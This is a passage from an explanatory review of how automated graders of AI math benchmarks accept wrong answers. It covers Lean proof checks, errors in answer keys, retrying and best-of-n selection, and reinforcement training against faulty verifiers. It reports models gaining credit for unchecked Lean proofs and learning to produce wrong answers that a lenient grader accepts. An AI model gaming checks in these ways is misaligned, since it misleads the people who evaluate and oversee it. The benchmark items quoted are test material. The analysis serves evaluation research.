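Allowing disproofs makes a false conjecture a fair task, but it also lets a faulty translation inflate the score even when the error makes the statement false. A model given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem could disprove it with three zeros. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount a similar case in which an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 124 because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended.

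In the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. When scores are this low, one faulty statement matters a lot, because each conjecture is worth about 1.5 percentage points. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but that total includes work outside the benchmark's rules.

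The scores may also understate what models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page ordinary proof. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Mathlib did not yet contain.

### What to check in a submitted proof

FrontierMath Erdős accepts a submission only if it passes Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Any checker of formal proofs needs to confirm the same things:

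1. The statement. The submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, must be identical to the benchmark's own copy. Otherwise a model could prove a similar theorem, or redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.
2. The axioms. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise a model could declare the conjecture an axiom and cite it.
3. No unfinished steps. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a file compile with part of a proof missing. It leaves a trace as an extra axiom, so the check on axioms also catches it.
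4. A fresh kernel check. A submission can switch off the kernel while it compiles, so Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again in a sandbox.

Models have received credit for proofs that the kernel never checked. In older versions of Lean, the `apply?` tactic could leave a step unfinished without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

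In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that it uses only the three standard axioms.

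Other formal statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. The post describes the proof's existence as the best evidence that the definitions are right. A wrong definition could well make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But an overly broad definition could make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof does not rule out that kind of mistake.

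## Errors in the answer key

A mistranslated Lean statement can cause a false positive even when the kernel works perfectly, and a wrong reference answer can do the same with any other grader. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 10. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 10 multiples of 10, but 30, 60 and 90 are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 10 − 3 = 23. If the problem's author forgot the overlap and stored 26 as the key, a grader that compares numbers perfectly will reject every correct response and accept 26 from a model that made the same mistake.

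Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts the flaws in benchmark questions into grading issues, incorrect answer keys and ambiguous questions. In all three cases the grader rejects a reasonable response, but each needs a different fix.

| Question | Response | Key | What is at fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price in dollars | $4.00 | 4 | The grader | Improve the comparison |
| How many numbers up to 100 are divisible by 6 or 10? | 23 | 26 | The key | Correct the key |
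| How many natural numbers are less than 10? | 10 | 9 | The question, because some mathematicians count zero as a natural number and others don't | Reword the question |

An audit that labels responses by comparing them with the answer key will find the grader's errors but miss any in the key itself. Huang and colleagues tested rule-based graders this way, so their error rates leave out any mistakes in the keys.

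### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose the grader itself makes no mistakes, and the model is as accurate on problems with wrong keys as on the rest. Then:

observed score = ((1 − w) × a) + (w × m)

Here w is the share of problems with wrong keys, a is the model's true accuracy, and m is the share of wrong keys that its responses match. The score is too low whenever a is larger than m, which is nearly always true of a strong model. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of the problems and matches 2% of the wrong keys scores 81.2%. A model that solves 5% but matches 10% of the wrong keys, because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, scores 5.5%, slightly above its true accuracy.

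Errors in the answer key mostly lower scores, whereas lenient graders raise them. These errors also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. To score 95%, a model would have to match at least half of the wrong answers, which should make its developers suspicious.

### When a match points to the training data

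A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may have seen the key in training. The match is stronger evidence of this when the model was unlikely to produce that answer otherwise. If the correct answer is 23 and the key says 26 because its author forgot an overlap, a model that also answers 26 is weak evidence, since forgetting an overlap is a common mistake. If the author had instead worked out 23 correctly but typed 32, a model that answers 32 has probably seen that answer somewhere, since hardly any faulty argument leads to it.

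Suppose a model that has memorised the key repeats it 80% of the time. If a model solving the problem from scratch gives 26 on 20% of attempts, a match is four times as likely with memorisation. If it gives 32 on 0.1% of attempts, a match is 800 times as likely. Several such matches on different problems would be very strong evidence, though the model may have seen the contest website or textbook that the answer key was copied from rather than the benchmark itself. On multiple-choice questions, a single match is weak evidence because there are only a few wrong options.

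A correct answer can also be suspicious. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement from the November 2023 round of HMMT, a high-school contest. The problem can't be solved without the question papers, but GPT-5 answered it correctly. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that contest material may have leaked into the training data, though a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

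### The FrontierMath audit

Early human reviewers estimated that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 had an error, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). That would be about 18 of the original 350 problems, but the true number was about eight times as high.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but said it would publish new scores only after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The numbers of corrections and removals come from the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, and the other columns are calculated from them.

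| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share of version 1 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

About 117 problems, a third of the 350, had been flagged by 11 May, and Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 147. So at least 30 or so of the faulty problems had not been flagged by then, and more if any of the early flags were false alarms.

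The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the gap between the early estimate and the final count. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of solving the problem can easily miss whatever the author missed. Epoch AI also keeps all but twelve of the problems private to stop models from training on them, so few outsiders could have spotted the errors.

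The 42% may include problems where the correction repaired the question rather than the key. Still, Digital Applied reports that scores rose across the board, as one would expect if wrong keys had been fixed, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. It also reports that Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%. If all 19 faulty problems in the old Tier 4 had wrong keys that no model matched, no model could have scored more than 62% on it. A higher score on version 2 than on version 1 is therefore not evidence that a model has improved.

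The errors also cast doubt on older estimates of models' limits. An October 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and estimated that they could solve less than 70%. Some of the other problems may have seemed out of reach only because correct answers did not match the key.

### Corrections to Omni-MATH

For Omni-MATH-2, Ballon and colleagues edited 647 of the 4,428 problems (14.6%). They repaired LaTeX, removed clutter and restored missing information, but did not systematically check the reference answers, so this figure is not the share of problems with wrong reference answers.

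They also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for a grader that compares final answers. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 came with an image, 54 ask for an estimate, and 25 are empty, duplicated or otherwise unusable, with some problems in more than one group. One of the image problems asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but the figure is missing. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked the response incorrect because the key was 23, so a model that guessed 23 would have been marked correct. GPT-5 said information was missing in 28 of the 61 image problems, and GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, marked all 28 responses incorrect.

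In a sample of 100 disagreements between the two judges, the mathematicians found eleven problems with wrong or incomplete keys and three with ill-posed questions. If the same share of all 338 disagreements involves faulty keys, then about 37 (0.9%) of the 4,181 problems kept for exact-answer grading have them. The real figure is probably higher, since this estimate leaves out problems with faulty keys where the judges agreed.

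One of the eleven problems is to find all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9² + 2² = 85 is five times 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 correctly answered that the solutions are all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), of which there are infinitely many. GPT-5 mini rejected this answer because it was instructed to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it for the wrong reasons.

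Telling the judge to trust the key is generally sensible, since a judge that overrules keys will sometimes overrule correct ones. But the judge could grade by the key and still flag possible errors in it in a separate field for a person to check.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. Some of its errors are copying mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes questions whose answer is B in the original source but C in MMLU. The paper also introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 manually rechecked questions from all 57 subjects.

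In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used language models to look for more errors in answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions on academic subjects to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, and it differed from the key.

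The key was wrong in 63 of these 69 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

One question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models correctly answered that net exports fall but GDP does not change. The purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

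Correcting these 61 keys would raise all twelve models' scores by the same amount, about 1.1 percentage points, so it could not change their ranking. A wrong key can affect the ranking only if the models disagree on the answer, and searching for questions where every model's answer differs from the key does not find such cases.

Checking for unanimous disagreement among the models misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, or 40%. If unanimity catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it caught imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions, of which only 114 are known. The estimate is probably too low, because errors that are hard for experts to notice may be hard for models too. A commenter on *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, an early forum post about such errors, had guessed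 that 1% to 2% of the keys were wrong.

### Finding bad keys by model agreement

The method works because a question usually has many possible wrong answers, so models that make unrelated mistakes on a problem with a numerical answer will rarely arrive at the same number. When several models agree on a number that differs from the key, the most likely explanations are that the key is wrong or that something in the problem led them all to the same mistake.

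*From Small to Large* (2026) tested how well twelve models' answers predict errors in the answer keys of a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 checked each key without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Number checked | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |
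| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the 125 flagged questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, and only 22 had a key that was plainly wrong. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a visual benchmark. It calls an official answer disputed if at most three of ten human annotators gave it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all the questions, but for 53% of the questions that every model failed.

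One reason a search for wrong keys can miss some is that a single model's mistake prevents unanimous agreement. If each of twelve models independently answers 93% of the questions correctly, all twelve will be right on only 42% of them, close to the 40% of wrong keys that unanimity caught in MMLU. Requiring only ten of the twelve to agree would catch 95%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of judges did.

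A looser rule also raises more false alarms. *From Small to Large* flagged 94 questions on which no model matched the answer key but at least eight models agreed on another answer. The reviewer upheld the flag in 59 of these cases and reached the same answer as the models in 45. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests models on contracts and other specialised texts, includes a review of 27 questions. The review supported the key in ten cases, found a defect or an insufficient source in 14, and left three as borderline.

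The second reason is that the models make the same mistake as the key. If all twelve models ignore the overlap and answer 26, their answers match the key, and a more lenient voting rule doesn't expose the error. This can happen when the key's author and the models learned from the same faulty textbook, or when the author used a language model to write the key.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) measured a similar kind of missed error in a search for debt limits in company filings. About 5% of the filings in which all four systems found no limit did state one by the researcher's definition. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the four systems shared, such as how they selected passages to read, rather than from all four overlooking a clause they had been given.

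Agreement among answers is also less trustworthy on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical benchmarks. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three of the benchmarks, and 79% of the time on the expert-level MedXpertQA. "Wrong" here means different from the key, so some of these cases may be key errors, but it is unlikely that most of the 79% are. On a benchmark as hard as FrontierMath, unanimous disagreement with a key is a reason to have a mathematician check the key before changing it.

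To find errors that the models share with the key, someone has to solve a random sample of the questions on which all the models agree with the key. The auditor in *From Small to Large* flagged none of the 60 such questions it checked, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%. The auditor was also a language model, so it might have made the same mistakes.

Correcting an answer key can introduce bias. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, first reviewed the rejected answers of only some models. The researchers realised that this was unfair to the other models, whose correct alternatives would still count as wrong. There were 18,866 different rejected answers, too many to check, so they reviewed every answer that appeared at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored all the models. This is fairer, though a correct answer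 that only one model gives may still be marked wrong. Rescoring should also include responses that the grader had accepted, because otherwise a model that matched a wrong key will keep its point after the key is corrected.

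## Retries, selection and training against a lenient grader

The error rates so far describe a grader that marks each response once and doesn't affect what the model does next. But a system may also use the grader's verdicts to decide when to retry, which of several answers to submit, or what a model learns in training. These are all forms of selection against a grader, meaning any procedure that keeps what the grader accepts. Because that includes wrong answers the grader fails to catch, selection can turn a small false-positive rate into a large one.

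### Retrying until the grader accepts

Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, and the grader accepts each wrong attempt with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all k attempts is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
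| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 83.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% |

A grader with a false-positive rate of 5% would pass 40% of unsolved problems after ten attempts. The top row uses the false-positive rate of the very accurate judge that Luong and colleagues checked. Even that judge would pass 18% of unsolved problems after 50 attempts.

In practice, attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. A model often repeats the same wrong answer, and a rule-based grader gives it the same verdict every time. If every attempt repeats the same wrong answer, ten attempts are no more likely to pass than one, so the chance stays at 5%. In a less extreme case, the false-positive rate is 10% on half the problems and zero on the rest. The average is still 5%, but at least one of ten attempts passes on only 33% of the problems. Changing the prompt between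 attempts makes a different wrong answer more likely, which brings the result closer to the formula.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make wrong acceptances more likely if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Even if their verdicts on that answer are independent, a majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time.

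### Using the answer key to decide when to retry

In the 2022 Codex study by Drori and colleagues, the system tried each question without examples, then tried again with solved examples if the first attempt failed. Davis asks how the system knew that it had failed. If it retried only when a program crashed, some programs should have run normally and given wrong answers, but the paper does not suggest this. Davis thinks it much more likely that the system retried whenever its answer differed from the recorded one. That would be cheating in a technical sense, although Davis does not allege deliberate misconduct. The results with examples would then need "a very large asterisk", if they counted at all.

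If Davis is right, the score could be misleading even if the grader never accepted a wrong answer, because someone using the system on a new problem has no answer key to show when to try again. Retrying helps most on questions with few possible answers. A program that answers "converges" and switches to "diverges" after a rejection will get every convergence question right. The rise from 71% to 81% on the course questions would then be partly due to extra attempts, whether or not the examples helped.

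### A perfect score on MIT coursework

A larger study the following year included retries in its published method. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions from 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4 solved all 288 questions in a random test set limited to questions with solutions and no images.

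GPT-4 was also the grader. It received the question, the reference solution and the answer, and gave a grade from 0 to 5. Any question without a perfect grade went on to the next prompting method:

| Method added | Reported solve rate | Questions left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 29 |
| Three similar questions with solutions | 93% | 20 |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 95% | 14 |
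| Criticism and revision of its own answer | 97% | 9 |
| Answers in the role of named experts | 100% | 0 |

Once an answer was accepted, its question was not tried again, so the score could only rise. The paper describes the process as continuing "until achieving a perfect score". As in Davis's account of the Codex study, the reference solutions helped determine which questions got another attempt. The 100% is therefore not the accuracy of any single prompting method, even if every grade was right.

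The grades may also have been too generous. The last method asked GPT-4 to name three experts and answer as each of them, so a question that failed at the start could get about six more attempts. Suppose GPT-4 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, the rate Cai and colleagues measured for a different judge on MATH-500. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of six wrong answers on 1 − 0.664⁶, or 91%, of the remaining questions. The score would rise from 90% to about 99% with no new correct answers.

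Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, reran the first stage, which used no examples, and began grading the answers by hand. They judged about 58% of the answers to the first 96 questions correct and 32% incorrect. Each remaining question was either invalid or had a mostly correct answer.

These figures suggest that GPT-4 was a very lenient grader. The true accuracy is at most 68%, counting as correct every answer the students did not judge incorrect. GPT-4 would have had to accept at least 22 of every 32 wrong answers (69%) to report 90%. At that false-positive rate, six more attempts at each remaining question would get almost all of them marked correct, so a perfect score would not be surprising.

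That estimate is rough because the 96 questions are a third of the test set and the students graded new answers, not the ones used for the published score. Some of the grades came from outside volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Chowdhuri and colleagues called the results preliminary and had not yet double-checked them. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

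The students' main criticism was that part of the test set was contaminated. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, some of the solved examples in the prompts were so similar to the test questions that they gave away the answers. This would inflate scores in the later stages even with a perfect grader, but it does not explain the students' low figure for the first stage, which had no examples.

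Three of the paper's authors, MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, released a public statement about it on 24 June 2023. iSchools reports that some of the authors had not expected the paper to appear as a preprint. Solar-Lezama told the *Chronicle* that MIT instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n generates n answers and submits the one a grader rates highest. The grader usually has no answer key, since anyone with the key would not need to search for the answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives how accurate the chosen answer will be.

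Retrying until the grader accepts is the simpler case. On a given problem, the accuracy of the accepted answer equals the grader's precision:

accuracy = (a × r) / ((a × r) + ((1 − a) × f))

Here a is the share of the model's attempts that are correct, r is the grader's recall and f is its false-positive rate. More attempts raise the chance that the grader accepts an answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is correct. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the grader's precision, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* also argues.

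The table applies this to a problem that a model solves on 10% of its attempts. The grader accepts 98% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It doesn't rank the answers it accepts, and the system picks one of them at random, or picks from all the answers if none is accepted.

| Answers generated | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer passes the same grader | Accuracy with a perfect grader |
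|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 64.7% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 51.3% | 98.4% | 87.8% |
| 100 | 52.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Selection is useful here because it raises the true accuracy from 10% to 52%. But the score from the grader that made the selection rises to 100%, and reporting that score would be a mistake. More attempts do not remove the inflation. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between automatic and human marking persisted as the number of attempts changed.

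Many graders give a numerical score, so the user can choose how high a score an answer needs to pass. A stricter threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. For best-of-n, Dorner and colleagues derive the accuracy from the whole curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − a) × n × ∫₀¹ [(1 − a)(1 − f) + a(1 − r(f))]ⁿ⁻¹ df

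The part after "1 −" is the chance that a wrong answer gets the highest score. Any of the n answers could be that winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − a. The expression in square brackets is the chance that another answer scores lower than the winner, which must be true of all n − 1 other answers. The integral averages over the possible scores of the wrong winner. With a perfect grader, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, the chance that at least one answer is right.

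With only two answers, all that matters about the grader is how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one. With a very large number, only the strictest thresholds matter, because the winner will have an extremely high score. If s is the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate at those thresholds, the accuracy approaches:

(s × a) / ((s × a) + 1 − a)

For a model that is right 10% of the time, a ratio of 9 gives a ceiling of 50% and a ratio of 81 gives 90%. The ceiling is 100% only if the grader can accept some right answers without accepting any wrong ones. Retrying with a stricter and stricter threshold approaches the same ceiling, usually with fewer attempts on average.

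Results from a few attempts therefore can't predict results from many. Dorner and colleagues prove that two graders can perform almost identically up to any chosen number of attempts, yet one ends at 0% accuracy and the other at 100% as attempts increase further. They saw a milder version of this on GSM8K, where Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers and two larger Qwen3 models graded them. The graders performed equally well with few attempts but clearly differed with more.

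Extra attempts can reduce accuracy if the highest-scoring answers are wrong more often than those scoring just below them. They can also do harm when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. On coding benchmarks, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

### How training depends on the grader

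In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, selection by the grader changes the model itself. The model writes several responses to a training problem, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of this signal depends on recall minus the false-positive rate. A correct response earns r on average and a wrong one earns f. If a share p of the responses to a problem are correct, the average reward is:

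(p × r) + ((1 − p) × f)

Subtracting this from r gives the expected advantage of a correct response:

(1 − p) × (r − f)

With a perfect grader the signal would be 1 − p, so grading errors multiply it by r − f. For the judge that Cai and colleagues measured, this factor is 83.8% minus 33.6%, so the signal is about half as strong as with a perfect grader. Some training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Grading errors also narrow the gaps between models' benchmark scores by the same factor, r − f.

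A weaker signal does not necessarily lead to a worse model. *Rate or Fate?*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, predicts that wrong responses eventually disappear whenever r is larger than f, and that grading errors mainly change how long this takes. If r equals f, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If r is smaller than f, training rewards wrong responses more than right ones and the model collapses.

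That prediction applies to random errors. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, at random each time. A wrong response earns 0.05 on average and a correct one 0.98, so training favours the correct one. Suppose instead that the same 5% of wrong responses pass every time. Each of those earns 1, at least as much as a correct response, so the reward does not discourage the model from producing them.

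Training methods often include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal outcome of training is a model that answers as the original would if it retried until the grader accepted. Their proof assumes that the grader always gives the same verdict on the same response. The ceiling on what retries can achieve might therefore apply to trained models too. Real training can fall short of that ceiling, because the model may end up giving whichever accepted responses are easiest to produce.

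### Repeatable errors in controlled experiments

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect grader. Without added errors, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

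| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong acceptances or rejections | Slower progress, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress to a similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower progress, but no collapse |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting them on both sides |
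| Accepts any response that contains a certain word | Stalls or collapses, depending on the word |

Wrong rejections did less damage because the model could learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, it rejected almost all correct answers at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a grader rejects every answer in some branch of mathematics, the model cannot avoid the rejections and cannot learn that branch at all.

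When the grader accepted wrong answers, the model learned to produce more of them. With a grader that accepted close answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Accepting close answers only if they fell on one side of the correct value gave a lower false-positive rate at the start but a worse final result, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

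The experiments with words show why an initial error rate is a poor guide. One word tended to appear in responses with sound reasoning, and rewarding it left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. Another tended to appear when the model wrote code and invented its output, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training, according to Gupta and Joshi.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader to measure how much better or worse than average responses were when they contained a given pattern. Rewarding a common pattern usually caused a collapse if the responses containing it were worse than average, and a stall if they were better. Rare patterns found in worse responses tended to disappear before they did any harm, but rare patterns found in better responses could spread and cause a stall.

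Using the perfect grader at every tenth step was enough to restore most of the lost accuracy when training had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. The model usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty grader rewarded. Once every response contained that pattern, the faulty grader no longer scored any response above the others, so the model learned only from the perfect grader.

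The experiments used simple sums and deliberately planted errors, whereas a real grader is likely to have several faults at once. They show what repeatable errors can do, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Training runs with real graders

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems with several real graders and tested it on six benchmarks. The model averaged 41.0% before training, and its best version reached 55.0% with Math-Verify as the grader. Adding a small general judge to reconsider the answers that Math-Verify rejected raised this to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. Further training with rules alone did not make up the difference, so wrong rejections limited the final result.

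The researchers then trained the small judge specifically for grading. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, this raised the judge's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, the best model trained with the judge averaged only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o, used as an independent check, marked fewer and fewer answers correct.

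The failure came from this particular judge, and other model graders did better. With xVerify-3B, a trained judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising. The untrained judge's rewards also stayed close to GPT-4o's, but it had shown serious weaknesses in direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to exploit them, so the same judge might fail with a stronger one.

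### When imperfect graders are good enough

Some studies conclude that graders do not have to be very accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code while randomly changing some of the verdicts on its code. The model's highest average unit-test score was between 0.869 and 0.906 whenever the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection were both between 5% and 30%.

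This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks, because the score was still 0.781 when both rates were 50%. At that point the verdicts carry no information, so much of the score in every run must have come from elsewhere, such as the model's existing ability. The useful range is therefore much narrower than it seems. Almost all the results also come from a single random seed, and according to the paper, they do not show whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections are worse in general.

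Gupta and Joshi's review tries to explain why studies of grader errors reach such different conclusions. These are some of the results it reports:

| Grader or error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
| Correct answers rejected by rules | Final accuracy of 51.8%, against 54.5% with those rejections repaired |
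| Keys replaced with the model's own wrong answers | Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of keys replaced and 9.8 points with all of them |
| Coding tests that accept some faulty programs | Training reward rose by 8.4 points with almost no change in accuracy on new problems |
| A 4-billion-parameter judge of code | Best score of 0.704, against 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of grading error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower the final accuracy if training stops early or keeps the model close to its starting point. Training stalls or collapses when the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. Repeatable errors that the model cannot exploit, such as those in the faulty coding tests, either do limited harm or reduce accuracy gradually.

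This explains most of the disagreement. The studies that found imperfect graders good enough mainly used random errors, while the study that replaced answer keys with the model's own mistakes called noisy data "destructive". The last row comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* itself, where a real but weak judge did much more damage than moderate random errors.

However, a low r − f can still lower scores when errors are random. In one set of coding experiments, a model scored 20.8 with an accurate grader. When r − f was only 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 if most were wrong acceptances. Under the simple theory, the two kinds of error should have done equal harm.

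The evidence also depends heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of these, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have gained more because it had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of the text. Results from such a model may greatly overstate how well training tolerates grading errors.

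Training can also make a benchmark's published error rates out of date. Suppose a benchmark's grader accepts 98% of correct answers, and accepted 2% of wrong answers when its designers tested it. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 50%. If training against a similar grader has taught the model to give wrong answers that pass 40% of the time, the model would score 69% with the same true accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore recommends remeasuring a grader's error rates whenever the model changes.

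## How to audit a grader for false positives

Training or a new set of problems can change a grader's error rates, but its verdicts alone don't show the change. Measuring the errors requires an audit, which means checking the verdicts against labels from a source other than the grader.

### Why the grader's own record is not enough

A researcher can't tell from a grader's verdicts alone how many of the accepted responses are wrong. If the grader accepted 3,000 of 5,000 responses, its verdicts would be the same whether all 3,000 were correct or 120 of them were wrong.

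Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for reinforcement learning, where one might expect a long training run to expose the errors eventually. Their record is generous. It holds every prompt, response and verdict, the model's parameters, and anything a program could calculate from these. They compare two training runs with the same starting model, the same grader and the same random choices. In the first run every accepted response is correct, and in the second some are wrong. The proof has three steps:

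1. Both runs begin with the same record.
2. If the records match up to some point, both runs choose the same next prompt and the model writes the same response. The grader returns the same verdict and training makes the same update, so the records still match.
3. The records therefore match throughout. Any alarm that depends only on the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so it is either a false alarm in the first run or a missed error in the second.

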